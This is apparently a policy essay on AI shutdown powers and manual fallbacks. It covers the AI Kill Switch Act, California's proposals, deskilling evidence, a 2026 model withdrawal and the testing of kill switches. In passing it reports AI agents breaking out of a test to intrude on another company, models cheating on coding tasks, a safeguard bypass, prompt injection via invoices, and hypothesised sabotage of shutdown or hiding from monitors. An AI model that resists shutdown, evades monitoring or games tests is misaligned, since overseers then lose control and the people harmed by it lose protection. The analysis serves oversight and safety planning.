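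Article 14 of the AI Act is unusual because it addresses the state a system is in after it stops. Overseers must be able to interrupt the system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state, and the wording covers only the AI system, not the process it is part of. If AI helps to keep the pressure steady in a city's water pipes, halting it in an orderly way is little use unless something else takes over the pumps. Elsewhere the Act says that backup or fail-safe plans "may" help to make a system robust, so it allows a fallback but doesn't require one.

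The duty under Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators postponed it that year. They set two new dates, the earlier of which is for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Paying supplier invoices is not on the list, so a company could run payment agents in Europe without any duty under Article 14.

The European trading rules require more than a "kill functionality". A firm must be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, which Knight Capital's staff could not do in 2012. It must also have arrangements for managing the orders and positions left after a stop, be able to shut down its algorithms without disrupting the market, and test its continuity arrangements every year.

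The American rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits before those orders reach an exchange, and to review the controls every year. It does not require a kill switch. The SEC enforced this rule against Knight.

Among the voluntary guidance, the advice on industrial control systems focuses most on what happens after the AI fails. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries advised plant operators to ensure that AI can fail without interrupting critical operations, and to include AI failures in their incident plans.

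### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the House on July 23, 2026. The bill would cover AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would apply to companies that run such a system, offer it to others, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

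Under the bill, a covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider, but not necessarily require, gentler safe-mode measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

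Officials could order any of the four actions once the Secretary decides that a "covered incident" has occurred. *Politico*'s report, which the congressman's site carries as Congressman Ted Lieu's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), described a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous". The text is narrower than that in one way, because a prediction of danger is not enough. It lists four kinds of incident:

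- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour by the system kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control

The last two require no minimum level of harm. Models already cheat on programming tasks, and an official could describe that as pursuing an unintended goal. The order must be "proportionate", which should rule out shutting down a whole model over one faked test result. But the company would have to comply first and argue that afterward.

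The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force after it asks. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and the request counts as refused if no answer comes. Defying the order can cost up to $20 million a day, or $140 million if the process takes the full seven days. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill doesn't require the court to leave the order in place while it considers the petition, so a judge could presumably suspend it.

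After an order, the company must preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means, and report to Congress. These provisions are sensible because people who stop an AI system in a hurry often lose evidence or miss a copy that is still running.

The bill might not have covered the incident its supporters cite. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that the sponsors released it days after a model "went rogue to hack another AI company". But the draft is dated July 13, a week before OpenAI connected its test agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face, and it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. The government could argue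 that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and that another company's servers don't qualify. Even then, the bill is aimed at technology that companies offer to others, and most of the activity came from a model OpenAI had not planned to release.

*AI Kill Switch Act*, an undated entry on the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, lists the bill as H.R. 9917 and "In Committee". In an August interview reproduced in his *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu said that Congress had to get it "across the finish line this year". If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

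Feldgoise and colleagues list two other federal proposals for AI kill switches, Senate bill 5417 and a bill from Representative Tom Kean of New Jersey, neither of which is law.

### California's second attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to fully shut down every copy they controlled. According to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all publicly opposed the bill, and critics complained of "technically infeasible requirements". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. An expert report he had commissioned, published in June 2025, left out the kill switch.

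The idea of requiring a kill switch returned after the incidents of summer 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on September 18, binds only state agencies, though it is sometimes described as a kill-switch order. It required them to report by November 16 on whether several changes to the law would be feasible and effective. One would require a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed out that the governor was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

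*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations issued on November 18. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for containing risk and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations also include a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The cap would limit what a company may develop, whereas a shutdown order deals with a system that is already causing trouble.

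Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models and report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days. The federal bill also allows 15 days, which is a serious weakness in a power that officials can use only after they know about an incident. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face on July 20, so a 15-day deadline would have let it wait until August 4 to tell the government.

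Independent verification also depends on who pays for it. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. One of the recommendations is that the state consider assigning auditors itself. That would help an auditor who has to tell a client that its kill switch failed. It will take time, though, because state officials have until May 1, 2027 just to publish the criteria for approving verification organisations.

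The recommendations are not yet binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". In the meantime, the state is relying on the courts. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in the week of the recommendations over cyberattacks by the company's agents. The lawsuit may produce compensation or deter other companies, but it will not stop an agent while it is acting.

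### Why a government might need the power

The simplest argument for letting governments order a shutdown is that the people an AI system harms cannot always stop it themselves. Hugging Face could shut the intruders out of its own servers but could not stop the agents at OpenAI. An outside authority could act for victims in that position. According to CalMatters, California's shutdown power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

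A company also has reasons to hesitate before stopping a popular model. It would lose revenue and annoy its customers, while much of the harm from running the model may fall on other people. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers cite the OpenAI incident as evidence that safety planning can't depend on developers' voluntary commitments alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the federal bill, which MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* calls a "commonsense safeguard". Perez's catalogue of AI incidents offers some support for this view. For most kinds of AI, it found that people lacked the authority to stop a system rather than the technical means.

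The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence for a government power to order shutdowns than supporters of that power suggest. OpenAI's staff misjudged the warnings rather than refusing to stop the agents, and a federal official would have known less than they did. The incident is a good argument for faster reporting and for making companies able to stop their systems quickly. The argument for government orders rests mainly on the possibility that a company will keep running a system it knows is doing serious harm, which has not yet clearly happened.

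That case is still worth preparing for, because if it arises, a legislature will have no time to write a careful law and officials will use whatever powers they have.

### The objections

The objection with the most evidence behind it is that governments could misuse the power to order a shutdown. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the Defense Department's measures against Anthropic, which included labelling it a supply-chain risk, were "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment", according to a Techdirt post. Anthropic had refused the department's demands about how it could use the company's model. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November. But an administration willing to punish a company for refusing its demands could also claim a "loss of control"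 over one of the company's models as a pretext for shutting it down.

A government could abuse its power to shut down AI systems even without a dedicated shutdown law. In June the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, according to Aldane's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. A dedicated law that listed the incidents it covered, required an audit and a report to Congress, and provided a route to court could be harder to abuse than powers Congress created for other purposes. The AI Kill Switch Act offers only part of this benefit, because it would add a new power and leave the old ones unchanged.

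Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that who orders a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified all "remain dangerously unclear". The federal bill is fairly clear about who gives the order, since it names the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. Frazier's other two objections are stronger, because "shut down such technology" could mean one version of a model or every product built on it, and the definition of loss of control is very loose.

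A shutdown power is only useful if the government can act before a court reviews the order, because an agent can do a great deal of damage while lawyers prepare their filings. That justifies a few days without review, but not treating an official's silence as a refusal and leaving the order in place with no end date. An order that expired after 72 hours unless a judge renewed it would allow the same quick response and require the government to be the one to go to court.

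The people who depend on the model have even less protection than the company that runs it. Suppose a firm's AI agents pay 1,200 supplier invoices an hour, averaging $500 each. Fifteen percent of the invoices are urgent, and each of the 12 clerks on shift can pay 20 an hour by hand. The bill covers the company that provides the firm's model, but the firm itself is far too small to be covered. If an order shuts the model down, the clerks can keep up with the urgent invoices, but 960 others pile up every hour. A request for reconsideration can take seven days. By then, even with 12 clerks on every shift, day and night, about 161,000 invoices worth $81 million are waiting, and many of them have become urgent.

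The firm could not ask the Secretary to reconsider, because only the company that received the order may do that. It might also get no warning, because the bill requires notice to users "to the extent practicable" but doesn't say the notice must come before the shutdown. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the bill doesn't repeat that duty for individual orders.

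A shutdown order cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The publisher of an open model can switch off its own servers, but copies elsewhere keep running, and their owners may be in other countries. The $500 million threshold would leave out publishers that give their models away and earn little from them. The bill requires the Secretary to consider how companies release their models when updating the definitions, which might bring more publishers under the duty without giving them any way to carry it out. Lieu's case for urgency was about "advanced closed-weight models", which stay on the developer's servers, and a shutdown power is most useful while the dangerous systems are of that kind.

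A shutdown order may go to the wrong party. Feldgoise and colleagues say that an official needs to know where an incident is coming from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to reach them. That party may be a cloud provider or a network operator. The federal bill lets the Secretary give orders only to a covered company, so if a stolen copy of a model is running on rented servers, the Secretary may have no power over the business that could shut them down.

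### What the texts leave out

| Text | Test of the stop | Time allowed for it | Fallback | Test of the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General testing before sale | None stated | Safe state required but not defined | None |
| RTS 6 | Yearly, with the continuity plan | Immediate cancellation of orders | Plans for leftover orders and positions | Yearly |
| US market access rule | Yearly review of the limits | Blocks orders before they leave | None | None |
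| AI Kill Switch Act | Audit after a real order | None stated | An option for officials to consider | None |
| California's recommendations, in the state's summary | Verified procedures | "Immediate" in an emergency | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The federal bill would not require a company to test its kill switch before an emergency. It would also excuse a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency because of a software fault might therefore face no penalty if it fixed the fault in time. California's proposed demonstration is much better on this point, particularly if the independent verifier chooses the date.

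Apart from the trading rules, these texts barely address actions already under way. The first ability the bill requires is stopping "inference", the computation that produces a model's output, but this does not affect orders the system has already sent. The bill also has no procedure for ending a shutdown, so a company that had fixed the problem would have no defined way to show it.

The largest gap is the lack of a test of the fallback. A regulator who doesn't know how a shutdown will affect hospitals, banks and utilities will either wait too long to order one or learn the effects only afterward. The bill suggests switching to an earlier version of the model, which is reasonable if the fault is new. But an earlier version may have the same fault, and an order against the whole product would shut down that version too.

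Lawmakers could base a better clause on the yearly continuity test that European trading firms must already carry out. A similar duty for essential services that rely on AI would take some staff time and expose a few weaknesses. But an official considering a shutdown order could then look up which of those services had recently worked without the AI model, and for how long.

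## Doing the work without the AI

To carry on by hand after turning off its AI, an organisation needs enough people who are still good at the work, and tools that function without the AI. The people taking over also need to know the current state of things, such as which payments have already gone out or how hot a reactor is running. All of these tend to deteriorate while the AI is doing well, because nobody is relying on them.

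### Enough people

The invented invoice company has enough people for now. Its agents pay 1,200 invoices an hour at an average of $500 each, 15% of them urgent, and each of the 12 clerks on shift can pay 20 an hour by hand. The number of clerks the company needs on shift is:

**clerks needed = invoices an hour × urgent share ÷ invoices one clerk can pay in an hour**

Today that is 1,200 × 0.15 ÷ 20, or nine, which leaves three to settle in-flight payments. The table shows what happens if the company triples its volume.

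| | Today | Triple volume, same staff | Triple volume, more staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices an hour | 1,200 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Urgent invoices an hour | 180 | 540 | 540 |
| Clerks on shift | 12 | 12 | 27 |
| Invoices the clerks can pay an hour | 240 | 240 | 540 |
| Urgent invoices left unpaid each hour | 0 | 300 | 0 |

A sound fallback can become inadequate as volume grows, even if no single month's increase looks alarming. Twelve clerks can cover at most 1,600 invoices an hour. If volume grows by 5% a month, it passes that limit in the sixth month and triples in just under two years. Staff cuts also reduce the number of invoices the clerks can cover. If two clerks leave and the company doesn't replace them, the limit drops to about 1,330.

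Even 27 clerks is a bare minimum, with nobody free to settle half-finished payments. Keeping today's margin would take 36. These figures count only the clerks on shift at one time. A week has 168 hours, and if a clerk works 35 of them on average after holidays and sickness, the company needs 4.8 employees to keep one desk staffed day and night. Twelve desks take 58 employees and 27 desks take 130. A company that bought AI agents to save on clerks will be reluctant to employ 130 clerks in case the agents fail.

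The company has two cheaper options. Simple software that fills in payment forms might help each clerk work faster, although 12 clerks would each have to pay 45 invoices an hour to cover the tripled volume. The company could also have the agents pay invoices several days before they are due, so that fewer are urgent when the agents are shut down. If only 6.7% of incoming invoices were urgent, the same 12 clerks could keep up. This is probably the better value, since the company would lose only a few days' interest on the money.

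### Bainbridge's ironies

This arithmetic assumes that a clerk who has watched agents pay invoices for two years can still pay 20 an hour. If the rate falls to 15, the 12 clerks can just keep up with the 180 invoices that arrive each hour, and at 14 they fall behind from the first hour.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that skill does fade. The paper is mostly about people who supervise automated industrial plants. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong.

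Physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and will then struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from clumsy corrections. The plant is also likely to be behaving oddly when an operator has to take over, so controlling it takes more skill than usual.

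Knowledge fades too, and people learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. A company that uses AI to pay invoices faces the same problem when it hires its first clerk who has never paid one.

Supervising doesn't keep people in practice either, because their attention fades. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could stay attentive for only about half an hour. Making them write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

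Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where that isn't possible. The invoice company could easily adopt the first suggestion. If each clerk paid invoices by hand for one hour of an eight-hour shift, the clerks would handle 240 of the 9,600 invoices that arrive, or 2.5%. People with insulin pumps get similar practice without choosing to, because their pumps leave automatic mode so often. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the greatest spending on training.

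The paper relies mostly on reasoning from experience rather than measurement, and the evidence it cites concerns control rooms. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) revisited the argument for a society that had come to depend heavily on complex technology, and the blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* extends it to office work done by AI agents under human supervision. The extension is plausible. Paying an invoice takes less precise timing than steadying a distillation column, so clerks may lose less skill, but they can still forget which suppliers need special treatment or what a forged invoice looks like.

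### Detecting polyps without help

The best measurements of lost skill with modern AI come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel through a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at what doctors found when the software was off. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on loss of skill.

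The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that nineteen experienced doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. That is a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

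This was a before-and-after comparison of past records, without random assignment. The later patients may have been healthier, or the season may have affected the results. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but three months on either side in a single country is limited evidence.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

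| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before first using it. Three doctors in each group had lower rates at the end, but others had improved. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, though ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss.

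The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are uncertain enough to allow a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Polish doctors were also still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI.

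The Polish study is more relevant to a fallback, where people who have been using the AI have to work without it, but it is also the weaker study. In all of these studies, the doctors still performed the colonoscopies themselves, and the AI only pointed things out. Clerks whose agents do the whole job get far less practice, so they could lose more skill than any of these doctors did.

### A sudden handover

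Even a fully skilled person can take over badly if they don't know the current state of the system. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran a plant by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

The invoice company can tolerate a slow start. If the clerks spend half an hour finding out where things stand, 90 urgent invoices pile up. The clerks can process 60 more an hour than arrive, so they catch up in an hour and a half. In an aircraft, the problem can't wait while the crew finds out where things stand.

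The best-known example is Air France Flight 447, which was crossing the Atlantic on June 1, 2009 when ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The aircraft was still flyable, and the speed readings came back within about a minute. But the pilot at the controls had raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recovered it, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot cut out, killing all 228 people on board. One accident can't show how often crews fail at this, and most such handovers end safely, but this one closely fits Bainbridge's description because it involved an unusual fault, misleading instruments and a manoeuvre that pilots rarely fly by hand.

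Drivers have even less time. At 100 km/h a car travels about 280 metres in ten seconds, which may be further than the driver can see. Bainbridge argued that when a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and that nobody should build the process if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. When a few minutes are available, she thought people could gain time with responses they had practised until they needed no thought. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically.

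### Seventy-two hours without AI

Advocates of tested fallbacks have suggested that a proper requirement for manual operation might oblige a chemical plant to show that it can run for 72 hours without AI, within agreed limits on errors.

Any one of three things would immediately restrict the AI to giving advice or switch it off. The first is a problem with the AI itself, such as corrupted sensor data or unstable adjustments. The second is a process getting close to the limits at which its safety equipment would shut the process down. The third is human doubt, such as when an operator sees that the AI's advice contradicts the gauges, or when security staff suspect an intrusion.

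The roles mostly go to people the plant already has:

- **Console operators** may declare an AI emergency when they see a trigger, without waiting for a distant AI team.
- **Shift supervisors** decide how long to keep the AI off, perhaps 24 to 72 hours, and when to shut down the unit.
- **Security staff** contain and investigate the fault but have no veto over urgent safety decisions.

The plant would also set a target time for reaching stable manual control, such as 30 minutes, and list what operators would lose without the AI. They would normally keep their control screens, hard-wired alarms, emergency stops, diagrams and written procedures. They would lose the AI's suggested settings, maintenance forecasts and alarm sorting. Losing the alarm sorting could cause the most trouble in the first half hour, when alarms arrive fastest.

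The proposal includes a hypothetical exercise. An AI system has helped run a high-pressure distillation column for three years when it starts to push the column too hard, and the operators turn it off. They expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes much longer. A junior operator realises that he has never run the column without the AI and has only seen it done on a training slide. The exercise illustrates what a real one might reveal, but it is not evidence that a real one would reveal the same problems.

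In the plants with published accounts, AI mostly advises people or adjusts settings on top of the existing controls, and separate safety equipment can still halt the process. In one exception, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control part of a plant by itself in a 35-day field test, and later put the approach into regular use. Nobody has yet measured whether chemical operators who work with AI lose the ability to manage without it.

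The proposal also needs to justify the number 72. There is a good reason to test for days rather than hours, because waiting work can become urgent as the backlog grows. Suppose that 5% of the invoices waiting at the invoice company at the start of each day become urgent during it. After one day 23,040 are waiting, so on the second day the backlog adds 48 urgent invoices an hour, and the clerks have room for 60. By the third day the backlog has doubled and adds 96 an hour. This brings the urgent total to 276 an hour, but the clerks can pay only 240, so the fallback fails on the third day after looking comfortable for two.

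But the right length depends on how long the AI might be unavailable. In June 2026, many companies lost access to a model for almost three weeks.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with added safeguards against misuse for hacking. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to the US government. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or take the model off the market.

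The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would comply by disabling both models for every customer. Customers of Amazon's cloud service also lost both models in all regions, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). They got no warning and no date for the models' return.

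Anthropic's other models kept working, so the easiest substitute was the older Opus 4.8. It is unclear how many customers switched to it. Some looked beyond Anthropic. 李 (2026), in *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？*, reported a surge of interest in open models. Yash Patel, who heads the AI company Applied Compute, said he had heard more from businesses about avoiding dependence on one supplier in the past month than in the whole year before. The withdrawal was only part of the reason, because rising prices were also pushing businesses to look for alternatives.

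Anthropic apologised for the disruption but gave no figure for its cost to customers, much of which was probably staff time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to block or reroute any software that called the two models, to record when access stopped and which substitute they used, and to check whether a vendor might still be sending requests to a suspended model. Companies without a list of their AI connections had to start looking for them on a Friday night, while those with a list could do the work in an afternoon.

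The withdrawal of Fable 5 was an easy test of fallbacks. The model had been on sale for three days, so hardly anyone had rebuilt their work around it, and whatever they had used the week before was still available. It would be much harder to lose a model after two years, when its predecessors have been retired and the clerks who did the work have taken other jobs.

The return was also incomplete. From July 1 customers could use Fable 5 again through Anthropic's own products, but those who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, according to The Decoder. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations with government approval. Anthropic (2026) had also added a stricter filter to Fable 5. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead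 and the user receives a notice. Some users soon complained that the new limits were interfering with ordinary coding work. When an agent works through the night, there may be nobody to see the notice, and Opus 4.8 may finish a task that Fable 5 began.

If the invoice company had lost its only model for those 19 days and relied on its clerks alone, about 438,000 invoices worth $219 million would have piled up. No realistic number of clerks could have kept up. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) argues that organisations need a plan for such a shutdown. For a long shutdown, the plan almost has to include other software.

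### Switching to another model

Many companies already have other models they could switch to. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) shows that the share of enterprises running three or more families of AI models rose from 68% to 81%. But a company that uses one model for coding, another for customer service and a third for invoices has no fallback for invoices unless it has tried one of the other models on them and has an account for that model large enough to handle the full volume.

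Whether switching helps depends on why the company stopped the first model.

| Reason for the stop | Would another developer's model help? |
|---|---|
| The developer withdraws the model or has an outage | Yes, if the replacement doesn't run on the same failed servers |
| The model misreads a certain kind of invoice | Often, but the replacement may misread it too |
| A sentence planted in an invoice misleads the agent | Only if the trick doesn't work on the replacement |
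| The agents' instructions are wrong or a tool is faulty | No, until staff correct them |
| A thief has altered the supplier list | No, the replacement would pay the same thief |
| A government restricts the most advanced models | Only if the restriction doesn't cover the replacement |

Models from different developers can share faults because their developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. In experiments by Sah and colleagues, small open models and a stronger Google model all tended to repeat an action when its confirmation was lost. A company that switched from one of these models to another to stop duplicate payments would have kept making them.

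The important figure is therefore the replacement's error rate on the cases the first model got wrong, which can be far higher than its usual error rate. Suppose that six in ten of the company's stops come from the model itself and the rest from its data, instructions or tools. If the replacement shares half of the model's faults, switching solves only three stops in ten. These figures are invented, but a company can estimate its own by running the replacement, disconnected from the bank, on saved copies of the cases that went wrong.

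The June withdrawal exposed another weakness that rival models share, which is that the government can restrict several of them at once. While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, also at the administration's request, so a business that wanted to switch to it might not have been allowed to. Anthropic maintained that other available models, including OpenAI's older GPT-5.5, could do what had alarmed the government in Fable 5. If officials had applied the same standard to every company, several of the most likely replacements would have become unavailable at the same time.

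No supplier can withdraw an open model that runs on the company's own servers, but the company has to pay for the hardware and have somebody who can run it. The most widely used open models are Chinese, according to 李, and some American companies would consider that a risk. An open model can also have the same faults as the model it replaces.

Clerks and a replacement model make up for each other's weaknesses fairly well. The clerks can start within the hour and don't depend on any AI company, but they can't keep up for weeks. The model can handle full volume for weeks, once somebody has established that it doesn't have the same fault as the one it replaces. Until then, the company can have it prepare payments for the clerks to check and release. If each check takes 90 seconds, half the time a clerk needs to pay an invoice from scratch, 12 clerks can release 480 payments an hour instead of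 240. At triple volume, the company would need 14 clerks on shift rather than 27 to cover the 540 urgent invoices an hour. If the replacement then turned out to be unsafe as well, those 14 clerks could pay only 280 of the 540 by hand.

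## Testing the fallback, returning to service and deciding whether to expand

A kill switch can break without anyone noticing because nobody is using it, whereas people usually notice a broken AI agent because work stops or goes wrong. The equipment that shuts down the reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed unnoticed in this way.

On February 22, 1983, the protection system signalled one of the reactors to shut down, but both of its circuit breakers stayed closed. Operators shut the reactor down by hand, then restarted the plant without realising that the automatic system had failed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' post *Fission Stories #106*. On February 25 both breakers failed again. An operator intervened about 30 seconds after the automatic signal, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item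 1.1*. Staff discovered the first failure only on February 26, when they looked more closely at a computer printout.

Both breakers had worked on February 20. Technicians had cleaned and lubricated them in January, after a similar breaker failed at Salem's other reactor. NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) lists dirt, wear and corrosion from the wrong lubrication as possible causes, so the January maintenance may have made the breakers less reliable.

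### How often to test

Chemical plants have the same problem with emergency valves and sensors. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that the chance of a hidden failure grows until a test reveals it. Engineers estimate the average chance that the equipment will fail when needed with a simple approximation:

**chance of failure when needed ≈ hidden failures a year × years between tests ÷ 2**

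The formula divides by two because a failure can happen at any point between tests, so on average it has existed for half the interval when a test finds it. If a kill switch develops 0.2 hidden failures a year, or one every five years, yearly tests leave a 10% chance (0.2 × 1 ÷ 2) that it won't work when needed. Monthly tests reduce that to about 0.8%.

The approximation assumes that each test finds every hidden failure and that repairs are quick. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses made-up failure rates to show the effect of testing only some of the parts. A valve tested fully every four years has a 3.2% chance of failing when needed. Adding a partial test every three months lowers this to 1.5%, but even hourly partial tests could not get it below 1.4%, because the parts they miss would still go four years without a test. Similarly, if a company tests its kill switch every hour but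 never checks whether its clerks can log in to the bank, the untested logins still limit how reliable the fallback is.

The approximation also assumes that emergencies are rare compared with tests. The invented invoice company has about ten faults a year, so a fault would expose a broken switch after about five weeks on average. A yearly test would nearly always come too late, but a weekly test would find about nine in ten broken switches before a real fault did.

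Another assumption, that hidden failures arrive at a steady rate, doesn't suit software. A breaker wears gradually, but a software switch usually works until somebody changes something. If the company makes 50 changes a year to its models, tools and permissions, and one in 250 disables the stop, that is again 0.2 failures a year, but a test straight after each change would find them the same day. After Salem, NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) told nuclear plants to test safety parts after maintenance for much the same reason.

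With AI, a change can also leave the switch intact but give it more to stop. For example, a new model might start sub-agents that the old one never used. Some changes come from outside, such as an update to the bank's software, so the company needs regular tests as well as tests after its own changes.

### The test plan

The company should run the cheapest tests first, since there is little point in interrupting real work to discover an expired password:

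1. Check each component.
2. Stop the agents in a copy of the system.
3. Inject faults into the copy.
4. Hold unannounced drills on the live system.
5. Run for a full period without the AI.

Component checks are simple. One tests whether the gateway at the bank connection refuses a payment when the flag is set to "stop". Another tests whether every clerk can log in and open the list of urgent invoices. The company can automate many of these checks and run them daily. Khan found that no framework's stop functions fully worked, using small test programs with no language model in them, so a company can cheaply repeat such checks whenever it updates its software.

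Engineers can run the agents on old invoices and a simulated bank in a copy of the system, then stop them at awkward moments, such as between the payment and the record of it. These tests can use the measure from *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), in which researchers told agents to halt after their first or second command and counted how many more they issued. Those models are now old, but anyone can make the same count with a new one.

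Engineers test the response to faults by causing them on purpose, because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that injects faults into messages between agents, calls to the language model and calls to tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its faults on incidents from 1,774 software projects, and makes some permanent, some brief and some intermittent. The invoice company could likewise make the simulated bank lose one reply, every third reply, or all replies for ten minutes.

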